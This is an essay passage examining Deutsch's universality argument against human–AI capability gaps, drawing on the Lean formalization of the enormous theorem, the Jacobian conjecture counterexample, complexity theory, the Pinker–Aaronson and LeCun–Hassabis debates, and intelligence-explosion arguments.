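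If they are right, Deutsch can fairly say that a person with a notebook has a bigger memory, not just a useful object. In his reply to Rees, he quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* answered that the understanding would then belong to Einstein and the pencil together, as in the Chinese room. But the same participant noted that, unlike the man in the Chinese room, Einstein stored the important points in his own brain after using the paper to remember things and catch mistakes, and could then reason further with them.

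Otto's address is also an easy case, because he can use it as soon as he reads it. Paper can store a long argument too, but someone who reads a page from the middle without knowing what came before can't use it until they decide which earlier pages matter, find them, and work out how they fit together. A commenter on the *Interview with Greg Egan* made a similar objection to Egan's very large notebook, arguing that conscious understanding requires enough working memory to model several things at once.

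Chunking partly answers this objection. A reader who has worked through ten pages can often replace them with a single idea and keep that in mind while reading on. This could work for everything only if every truth divides into pieces small enough for us. Halford's team deliberately chose problems that are hard to divide. Participants could still have found the answers by subtraction, but without the overall view that chunking is supposed to provide.

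### The enormous theorem

Mathematicians have produced an explanation far too long for anyone to take in at one sitting. It concerns *groups*, which describe symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group, because doing any two in a row gives another of the 24, and each can be undone. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which fall into several infinite families and 26 exceptions. The proof that the list is complete runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

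A person who read ten pages a day, which is fast for difficult mathematics, would need 1,500 days to finish, or just over four years without a day off. Very few people would attempt it. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker therefore treat trust and consensus as part of the theorem's history.

Computers can remove some of the need for trust. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean so that a computer could check it. They found many small errors in the published work and 34 more noteworthy problems, the most serious of which affected a key result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton,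 Ilin and colleagues, takes a different route to that theorem.

The mistake shows a drawback of chunking. Mathematicians who rely on a theorem treat it as a single finished piece and seldom recheck its proof, so they don't notice errors in it. A computer proof checker goes through the proof of every theorem used each time it runs. Deutsch holds that a mind needs error correction to reason at unlimited length, and here a computer provided error correction that people had lacked.

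The Lean version is even harder to read. It has 43.1 million lines, so at 50 lines to the page and ten pages a day, a person would need 236 years to read it. A line of Lean may contain less than a line of an article, but even someone reading ten times as fast would need more than 23 years. People can know that the theorem is true without reading the Lean version, but they have to trust Lean, and somebody has to make sure that the statement the computer checked is the one mathematicians had in mind.

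People who want to understand the theorem can read a 350-page overview by four specialists, which Scientific American compared in 2015 to CliffsNotes, the study guides for students who haven't read the book. Reading it takes five weeks at ten pages a day. Its readers take most of the details on trust but can see how the main parts fit together. Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, reported that another group was partway through rewriting the whole proof. Bessis opens his essay on AI and mathematics with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that explains why people do this work: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding."

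So people can *check* that a result is true without *following* the argument, which means seeing that each step is valid. They can also follow every step without *understanding* why the result holds. Someone who understands it knows which ideas the proof depends on and what would go wrong without them. Computers have made checking much easier, and with enough years a person could follow the classification too. It is less clear that time alone would bring understanding, and a much shorter result shows why.

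### Digesting the Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If it is never zero, two inputs that are very close together can't give the same output. The conjecture was that no two inputs could then give the same output, however far apart, so another map of the same kind could always undo the first.

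On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. The paper's computer check of the counterexample is dated the same day.

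People can also check it by hand. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For an input (a, b, c), the third number in the output is 2a − 3a²b − a³c. For the second input, this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The remaining numbers take a few more lines of school arithmetic.

A reader can therefore check and follow the whole counterexample in an afternoon and still find it baffling. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), that in this form it looks like "a massive miracle". More than a thousand terms could appear in the determinant alongside the −2, and all of them cancel. A map of this kind has far fewer adjustable coefficients than terms that must cancel, so nobody would expect to find one by random search.

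A geometric explanation was already available when Tao wrote his post the next day, and he rewrote it with as few unexplained coincidences as he could. Multiplying x − 1 by (x − 2)(x − 3) shows its main idea. Someone who sees only the product can't tell which factor was on its own, because x − 2 times (x − 1)(x − 3) and x − 3 times (x − 1)(x − 2) give the same result, so three different inputs share one output. But someone who also knows that the single factor was close to x − 1 can tell which one it was, since the other two aren't close to it. Multiplication therefore loses information overall without losing any locally, which according to the conjecture could never happen with the maps it describes.

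The remaining work is to turn this into a map with three variables. A linear factor has two coefficients and a quadratic one has three, so the pairs form a five-dimensional space. Halford's remark about five dimensions looks doubtful here. Tao fixes the scale of the factors and takes a three-dimensional slice, which must be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. There are essentially three ways to cut the slice, and only one meets this requirement. Tao, one of the world's best mathematicians, could prove this by calculation, but he wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation, so he was following this step without fully understanding it.

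The standard treatment would use modern algebraic geometry, but Tao also preferred the language of analysis because of his background. In effect, he rebuilt the argument from chunks he already had. Different readers may want different explanations. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but regarded its coefficients as unexplained. Tao's construction produces those coefficients, though whether that explains them is a matter of taste.

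This is encouraging for Deutsch. A machine helped find a counterexample that looked like a miracle, and within about a day people understood most of why it works. AI helped them understand it too, since Tao disclosed that he had discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. But this counterexample fits in three lines and rests on an idea that any student of algebra can follow. Nobody has yet reached a similar understanding of the 17 million lines that prove the Riemann hypothesis. The case also shows that a short argument can be hard to understand. Tao needed a better way of looking at it, and reading faster or having more room for notes wouldn't necessarily have helped.

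### Adding hardware to people

Deutsch relies on added hardware as well as notebooks. He told Patel that with such hardware people could match the speed and memory of "any other entity that is in the universe". No known law of physics forbids this, so he may well be right that it is possible.

He doesn't say when people will be able to do it. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers imagined that people in the distant future might plug a module into the brain for extra short-term memory. Halford's participants lacked such a device, and more paper wouldn't have helped them see a five-way interaction at once. To build one, engineers would have to know how the brain holds things together in working memory and how to let it hold more, whereas adding memory to a computer is routine. An AI could therefore have the advantage for a long time, even if humans could eventually catch up.

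The speed of the connection between people and computers also matters. Everything people now learn from a computer has to pass through their senses and then through working memory. If a device instantly does nine tenths of the work on a problem, and the brain does the rest at its usual pace, the person finishes in a tenth of the time. They can go faster only by letting the device take over part of the remaining tenth.

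Clark and Chalmers would say that something can be part of a person's mind even if the connection to it is slow. They imagine a woman called Lucy whose brain has a poor link to her memory. She takes longer to remember where the museum is, but she still believes that it is on 53rd Street. They grant, however, that we would hesitate to say this if she struggled to retrieve the address and often failed. A person linked to an AI's vast store of ideas might have the same trouble retrieving most of them.

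Someone who let a device do more and more of their thinking might also wonder whether they would still be the same person at the end. Clark and Chalmers make it easier to accept that they would, because they regard Otto himself as a combination of a body and a notebook. Ordinary growth is reassuring too, because nobody concludes that an adult is a different person from the child they once were, or that a subject the adult now understands was closed to the child forever. The forum participant who accepted that a future self could understand anything compared that self to an adult looking back at kindergarten. A child of that age could learn to carry out the steps of Boolean logic, the rules for combining true and false, but would have no idea what they were for, and the adult couldn't explain to that child how group theory applies to semiconductors.

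A child's brain develops into an adult's without anyone having to design the missing parts, unlike this kind of augmentation, and that difference matters for Deutsch's argument. If a person keeps a small part of their old brain and connects it to a machine that does nearly all the thinking, the result may be as capable as any AI, but mostly because it is an AI. Its abilities would show little about what humans can understand. By the same standard, an ape would count as a universal explainer if someone could attach a human mind to it.

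Tools that people can use without surgery don't close the gap by themselves either, because AIs can use them too. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. The company says both researchers and AI agents can import the library's definitions and theorems into new proofs. Such a library helps both mathematicians and AIs a great deal, and AIs can search it directly without reading it off a screen. For Deutsch's argument to work, humans would have to gain *more* from the tools than AIs do, at least until they caught up.

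The simplest way to keep up would be to let an AI do the thinking and act on its answers. Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's beliefs might sometimes be stored in another mind, such as that of a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator, if the person trusts and relies on them enough. Perhaps a client whose accountant always knows the size of the tax bill knows it too. But the client still doesn't understand tax law, and couldn't tell whether the accountant had missed a deduction. A person who relied on an AI for physics would be in the same position, unless they went back over its work and learned the physics themselves.

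## What a mind can do in principle and what it can do in time

Conclusion A, that no mind could exceed humans in range, puts no limit on how long humans might need to review an AI's work. Even if the conclusion is true, how humans and AIs compare in practice depends on their competence, meaning what each can do with the time, memory and data available.

### A word every 31,700 years

A large language model produces each word by doing arithmetic on its stored numbers. If one word takes a trillion operations, to use a round figure, a person who did one operation a second, without sleep or mistakes, would need about 31,700 years to produce it, more than twice as long as people have farmed. A 300-word answer would take 9.5 million years.

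Sharing the work would make it faster. Eight billion people each doing one operation a second could finish a trillion operations in about two minutes if the work divided perfectly. In practice it would take much longer, because many steps need the results of earlier ones, and people would have to carry those results around the world on slips of paper.

Nobody would try to learn from a model this way. People can often grasp a finished idea much faster than anyone could have found it, as Tao did with the Jacobian counterexample. But premise 1, that a human with paper can run any program that any mind could run, guarantees only the slow method, and any faster one depends on somebody finding a good explanation.

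Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares the human with the notebook to an ant. With billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, an ant could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant has ever existed or ever will. Deutsch would object that a person knows what to do with a notebook and an ant doesn't. That is a fair point about what a person can do in principle, but the person would still work too slowly to finish even the first word in a lifetime.

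A mind that thought just as a human does, but 10,000 times faster, would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. While its human colleagues slept for eight hours, it would have nine years to work, and in the morning they would have nine years of notes to read. If one of them took a minute to answer a question, it would wait for what seemed like a week. The colleagues could understand anything in the notes, but they would never have time to read them all.

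### More time, more problems

The mathematicians Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that this kind of inequality has no upper limit. According to their *time hierarchy theorem*, a machine with sufficiently more time can solve problems that no machine could solve in the shorter time. "Time" here means the number of steps a program needs in the worst case, as a function of the input's length, n. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² steps but not in about n steps. Others need more than n^4999 steps but no more than about n^5000.

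The proof uses a puzzle designed to defeat every fast program. The input is the text of some program, n symbols long. The task is to find out whether that program would answer yes or no within n² steps if it received its own text as input, and then to give the opposite answer. (If it wouldn't finish in time, the correct answer is yes.)

A universal machine can solve the puzzle by running the program, counting its steps and reversing the result. This takes somewhat more than n² steps, because the machine also has to count and look up each instruction. But no program that always finishes within n² steps can solve the puzzle, because when such a program runs on its own text, the correct answer is by definition the opposite of its output.

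Two machines can therefore both be universal even though one, given more time for each problem, solves everything the other does and more. Aaronson's ceiling, the level of power that no kind of computer can exceed, exists only when time is unlimited. When time is limited, there are endless levels of power below it.

The theorem applies less neatly to a mind that is simply faster. For Turing machines, it compares how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so fixed multiples such as 10,000 make no difference. Theorists have proved a sharper version for some models closer to real computers, in which even a fixed multiple of the time is enough to solve more problems. The puzzles in these proofs are artificial, so the theorem doesn't show that there are problems people care about that an AI could solve in a human lifetime and a human couldn't. It does show that we have no reason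 to expect two minds to be equally competent just because both are universal.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His main example was chess. Playing it well means exploring a tree of possible moves and replies, which humans lack the speed and memory to do. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun points out that anyone can buy a $30 gadget that will beat them at chess.

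Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universally intelligent system would act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis makes a weaker claim about a general system, that its architecture can *learn* anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He called both human brains and today's large AI models "approximate Turing Machines". He also thought it amazing that people whose brains had evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

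LeCun reportedly granted in reply that a person with an endless supply of pens and paper is universal, but said such a person is hopelessly inefficient at most problems. If a chess engine does a billion operations a second and thinks for a minute about its move, the world's best player could find the same move by working through the engine's program on paper. At one operation a second, that would take about 1,900 years, far longer than a chess game allows.

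Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues set out the argument more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player ever, isn't good at chess compared with computers and only seems good because other humans are worse. They think evolution made people good at what their survival depended on, and that people can't see their own blind spots. Even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, they write, limits on memory, time and attention leave us able to handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

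They add that humans can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, and a rough count supports this. Some tasks turn a row of yes-or-no signals into a single yes or no, as when someone looks at a picture and says whether it contains a cat. With n signals there are 2^n possible inputs, and each input could have either answer, so there are 2^(2^n) different tasks. Three signals allow 256 tasks, and ten allow about 10^308.

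Now suppose that a brain has 10^14 connections and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. The brain then has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) settings, and it can't perform more different tasks than it has settings. With 52 signals, there are already more tasks than settings, and each eye sends the brain about a million signals.

This is a strange argument for human limits, because it applies to every finite machine. A computer with 10^20 bits of memory would have the same trouble at 67 signals instead of 52. Nearly all the tasks that neither a human nor that computer can perform are random lists of answers, with no rule to understand, so Deutsch can concede all of these tasks without giving up anything he cares about.

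The chess example is more damaging, because chess has simple rules and humans have tried hard to master it. But LeCun and Hassabis hardly contradict each other, since Hassabis is talking about range, or something close to it, and LeCun is talking about competence. Hassabis could be entirely right about human brains even if the systems his company builds came to outperform them at everything. LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess does apply to the $30 gadget, which can't invent a game and which people worked out how to build.

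### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides also accept the *no-free-lunch theorem*, according to which no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible problems. David Wolpert published a version for machine learning in 1996.

Suppose three switches control a lamp in some unknown way. The switches have eight possible settings, and a learner has seen what the lamp does in six of them. The other two could turn out in four ways: on and on, on and off, off and on, or off and off. If all four are equally likely, any prediction will get one of the two right on average. So if the lamp has so far been on exactly when the first switch was up, a learner who expects this pattern to continue will do no better on average than one who expects it to break. In general, when all yes-or-no problems count equally, every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on cases it hasn't seen.

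Hassabis concedes that, because of this theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of thing it learns. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and conclude that a truly general AI is impossible. They add that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each.

This argument depends on counting all problems equally. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that nearly all of the problems in this average have random answers, so nobody could learn anything from them. They measure how much pattern a string of binary digits has by the length of the shortest program that prints it. At most about one string in half a million has a program that is shorter than the string by 20 digits or more. But real-world data usually compress very well.

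They also found that real problems from different fields share structure. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays, into images and gave these to networks designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, yet the researchers could prove that the networks would do well on new cases. The language model GPT-3 favoured simple sequences of numbers over complicated ones, and so did untrained language models. A single type of network, the transformer, now does many tasks that used to need separate specialised programs.

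This largely answers the argument about energy, which assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the next. It also allows for a learner general enough for our world, where most things worth learning have some pattern. The theorem applies equally whether that learner is a human or a machine.

The theorem is more of a problem for premise 3, the claim that there is only one method of creating knowledge. On average across all possible worlds, counted equally, people who guess and criticise predict no better than people who toss coins. They do better in this world because their guesses suit it, and another mind's guesses might suit it better.

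### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued on Scott Aaronson's blog that "general intelligence" is a meaningless idea. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence.

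Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence but offered an example he thought almost anyone would accept: an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would have the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak. If minds are computations, such an AI is possible in principle, because it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron.

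Aaronson then added sped-up versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen and Pinker himself, along with thousands of copies. He thought they would soon leave the original humans with little to do except understand and apply their results. They would run intellectual rings around us, "not exactly as we do around chimpanzees, but not exactly unlike it either".

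This example is consistent with everything universalists claim. A simulated Einstein has a human mind, so none of its ideas would be outside human range. The gap between the simulated Einsteins and us comes entirely from their speed and number. The example also fits Aaronson's 2008 argument that AIs would not be incomprehensible to us, since he still expects people to understand the results.

Pinker replied that Einstein's genius did not extend to every field. Einstein made little progress in challenging quantum physics, and he proposed world government as the way to achieve world peace. Pinker argued that most people would not consider a machine superintelligent for producing such advice in seconds. He also doubted that speed helps much in science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. A thousandfold speed-up would therefore be a "rounding error"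 in the time needed to find the right one.

The table gives the largest problem a faster machine can solve in the time a slower one takes to solve a problem of size n.

| Steps needed | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 × n | 1,000,000 × n |
| n² | about 32 × n | 1,000 × n |
| 2^n | n + 10 | n + 20 |

If theories were strings of binary digits and a scientist had to try them all, working a thousand times faster would let the scientist cover theories only ten digits longer in the same time. Pinker concluded that scientists make progress by searching the tiny part of the space of possible theories where true ones are likely to be, which takes a better mind and not just a faster one.

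Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". His AI was a simulation of Einstein, so it was already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories before he sped it up. He could have imagined a mind better than Einstein at finding shortcuts, but he wanted an example that nobody could call impossible.

I think Aaronson has the better argument, because the real Einstein didn't try theories one by one and a faster Einstein wouldn't either. Pinker may not have wanted this, but his argument also implies that a mind that made better guesses would get much further ahead of us than one that was only faster.

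Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, made a better objection in the comments. He imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution, and who then became a thousand times faster. The scientist would probably have produced thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs, even though their IQ might have been as high as Einstein's. Davis granted that a faster Einstein could have written the great papers of 1905 in a day and reached general relativity within a week, but he didn't think anyone could be confident about how much would have come after that.

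Einstein spent his last decades on a unified theory that never worked, which gives Davis some support. Aaronson accepted that a thousand years might have added little to what Einstein achieved, but called this a radical position that nobody should assume by default. A single mind might well get stuck in its habits, but that seems less likely for a crowd of different minds who can criticise one another, as in Aaronson's full example.

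Pinker also argued that scientists need data, and that clinical trials, space probes and particle accelerators produce it only as fast as physical processes allow. Suppose a project takes ten years, half spent on thinking and half on experiments. If the thinking goes a thousand times faster, the project still takes five years and two days. For the mind that thinks 10,000 times faster, waiting a day for cells to grow would be like waiting 27 years.

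This limit affects some fields much more than others. Mathematicians need no laboratory, which may be one reason AI advanced so quickly in mathematics in 2026. Physicists have sometimes had the data they needed long before anyone made good use of them. Mateus Araújo, another reader of the blog, argued that the theories behind special relativity existed by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have found it 43 years before Einstein. The delay is harder to avoid in medicine, since nobody can find out by thinking whether a drug is still safe after five years. Faster thinkers could still choose better experiments and run more of them at once.

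When the two men resumed the argument a month later, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine although no single physiology could produce them all. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, proposed considering a mind that surpassed von Neumann in insight, and not only in speed, as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. He saw no reason why physics should forbid such a mind. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a shortage of energy kept human brains small, and our ancestors gained nothing from understanding algebraic number theory. It would be surprising if evolution had come anywhere near the limit under those conditions.

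### Hard problems and good enough answers

Exponential problems limit machines too, and some writers have concluded that AI will never be far ahead of us. Their argument, as Gwern sets it out, is that most problems that matter quickly become impossible to solve as they grow, so even the best possible mind could solve only slightly larger ones than we can, and that solving these would bring only small gains, with little effect in the long run.

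The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible trips, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly two years to check them all. With 25 cities it would need almost ten million years.

But these figures are for the most naive method. People have used cleverer ones to find the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible, which would add less than five kilometres to a journey of 10,000. Gwern gives this as a typical case. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but a delivery company only needs a very good answer in an ordinary case.

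Some problems require an exact answer. A nearly correct key won't decrypt a message, and if a cipher has no flaw, the only way to break it is to try every key. A computer that tried 10^18 keys a second could need 11 trillion years to find a 128-bit key, and one a million times faster could still need 11 million. Universalists and their opponents can agree that an AI would be as unable to break such a cipher as we are.

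Even so, a spy can read encrypted messages without breaking the cipher. Gwern describes how, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, stole keys and exploited software flaws. A mind that can't solve a problem may be able to replace it with an easier one.

A problem can be hard for computers and even harder for people, so its difficulty is little evidence of who is better at it. The AI proofs of 2026 exposed this flaw in an argument by the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who said that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so the people who work on them need not fear running out of work, at least for now. In a passage Gwern quotes, Aaronson writes that AIs wouldn't need a fast solution to every hard problem, only imperfect shortcuts that were better than the imperfect ones evolution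 gave us.

How much better than us other minds would have to be to gain a large advantage depends on how rewards vary with performance. A company that shortens its delivery routes by one per cent saves about one per cent of its fuel, but a runner who is one per cent faster than everyone else in a race wins the whole prize. Gwern's example is a match between Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 and Komodo, the top chess program of 2016, at 3358. The Elo formula gives Komodo about 94 per cent of the points in a single game. If there were no draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Neither player is close to perfect, and Komodo needs to be only a little better at most moves to win.

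Small advantages can also build up outside games, as when an investor earns slightly more than everyone else each year and reinvests it. Not every advantage builds up, because rivals copy good ideas and luck can outweigh a small difference in skill. Gwern claims only that every step of the complexity argument must be true for it to work, so it fails if small advantages add up in even a few important areas.

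Gwern also points out that extra neurons already bring diminishing returns in animals. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's 760 million or so, and hardly anyone would say that each extra neuron added as much as the ones before. Yet the difference was enough for humans to transform the planet. Universalists will answer that humans did this because they crossed a threshold, not because they had more neurons. But a threshold can't explain the difference between Davis's mediocre scientist and Einstein, who had the same explanatory range and brains of similar size.

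## Universality as an objection to an intelligence explosion

A mind better than ours at research could do research on AI. If it built a better AI, which then built an even better one, the gap between humans and AI might grow faster and faster. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an intelligence explosion in 1965.

### Good's argument

Good put the argument in two sentences, which Salvaggio quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In steps, it runs:

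1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines even better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

Step 3 doesn't quite follow. By definition the machine is a better designer than any person, but its best design might still be worse than the machine. Good has a partial answer, because the people who built the first ultraintelligent machine would already have designed something better than themselves, and a better designer could presumably do the same. Step 4 also requires each generation to bring a worthwhile gain without taking much longer than the one before. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he gave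 no reason in those two sentences to expect the gains to continue.

Good's definition doesn't mention range, so a machine could satisfy it by being much faster and more skilful than any person.

### The universalist objection

Defenders of Deutsch reply that step 4 fails because the first general AI would already be a universal explainer, and no mind can have a greater range than that. The AI could design a successor that was faster or knew more, but not one of a higher kind. They add that people could use the faster hardware too, and that the AI would have to create new knowledge as people do, by guessing and criticising.

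If conclusion A is true, universality is a good objection to one picture of the explosion, in which each generation surpasses the last as humans surpass apes. But it leaves room for large gains in speed and knowledge. If Deutsch is right, people were already universal explainers tens of thousands of years ago, yet for most of that time they used much the same tools as their grandparents. Then, within a few centuries, people with the same kind of brain built railways, antibiotics and computers. The range of what people could explain was the same before and after, so it can't have determined how fast knowledge grew. Deutsch credits modern progress to a culture that encourages criticism. If a change of culture could speed up human progress that much, universality gives no reason to rule out a comparable change among AIs.

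The claim that an AI's knowledge grows "as it does for us" can refer to the method or to the pace. The objection requires both to be similar, but Premise 3 is only about the method, so it can't support the objection by itself.

Universalists also say that a person could, in principle, make any discovery an AI could make. They are right, but in an intelligence explosion it would matter who made a discovery first and how many more followed before anyone else learned it.

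### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. His reasons are almost the opposite of Deutsch's. Deutsch thinks human intelligence is completely general, while Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.)

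Chollet held that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges. Chollet concluded that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and changing nothing else.

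He saw civilisation, with its books, computers and mathematics, as the system that improves itself, and he called its pace over thousands of years roughly linear. No individual person can build an AI better than a human, so he expected no individual AI to be able to build one better than itself. He expected AIs to contribute to civilisation's improvement as earlier tools had.

Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are also part of a larger system, and this didn't stop humans from becoming much more capable than chimpanzees. He agreed that every mind needs some experience of its situation, but denied that it must need a lot. The program AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself for three days and became far better than human players, who had centuries of recorded games to learn from. Go favors Yudkowsky's argument, because the board and the rules are the whole environment and a computer can reproduce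 them exactly. Chollet's point is stronger in medicine, because a computer can't reproduce a patient exactly. AI research is somewhere between the two, since its experiments run on computers but use a lot of scarce computing power.

Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are too alike to test this. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. It couldn't have contained much new machinery either, because natural selection doesn't much favour a combination of genes that few people have. If an ability depended on ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Deutsch also thinks that nearly all humans have the same basic equipment, but he infers that no mind could have a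 greater range, whereas Yudkowsky infers that humans occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

Yudkowsky was especially surprised by Chollet's claim that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster and had computers to work with, but couldn't do new experiments in physics or biology. He accepted that other things would hold them back, but guessed that AI might still advance 50 times faster.

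### Whether intelligence is one growing quantity

In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet complained that the idea of an explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Good's words are easiest to read as a claim that a single quantity, general intelligence, rises with each generation of machines. Thorstad is willing to grant that such a quantity exists, but he asks what a millionfold increase in it would mean. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and it is hard to say what that means.

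Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. But whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means outscoring the opponent by about ten to one, 800 by a hundred to one, and 1,200 by a thousand to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Neither number is the true amount of chess intelligence. This supports Thorstad's demand for a clear measure but weakens his use of ratings as evidence of slow growth.

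Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Turing, whose work led to the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such machines. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

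This helps universalists less than it seems to, although they also deny that there is a scale on which machines could climb indefinitely far above us. As Chalmers noted, his argument works equally well with another word in place of "intelligence". An explosion requires only that AI systems get better at the tasks that make up AI research, whether or not those tasks draw on a single general ability. Thorstad's remark about Turing's machines also no longer applies to the best AI systems. Salvaggio reports that, according to Anthropic, its Claude models were writing 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software by May 2026.

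### An explosion without a qualitative gap

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 copies of an AI that is exactly as good at research as a competent human scientist. In a year, the copies find a way to run the same AI with half the computing power, so the same chips can run 2,000 copies. How long the next halving takes depends on how much harder it is to find than the first. The table gives the months needed for each halving, assuming that twice as many copies do twice as much research.

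| Research needed for each halving | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Twice as much as the last | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Three times as much as the last | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

In the first row, the times add up to less than two years however many halvings there are, so in theory the number of copies becomes infinite by the end of the second year. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. They add that obstacles in real systems usually slow the growth long before it approaches infinity. Growth is steady in the second row and fades in the third.

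In all three rows, every copy has the same range as a human throughout. We can't tell from universality which row is closest to the truth. So even someone certain that no AI could be qualitatively superior to us would have to allow for an explosion in what AIs can do. AIs might think millions of times faster than people, multiply rapidly, coordinate better than any human organisation, and match the best human in every field at once. If they also learned to make better guesses, or to edit their own programs, the growth could be faster still.

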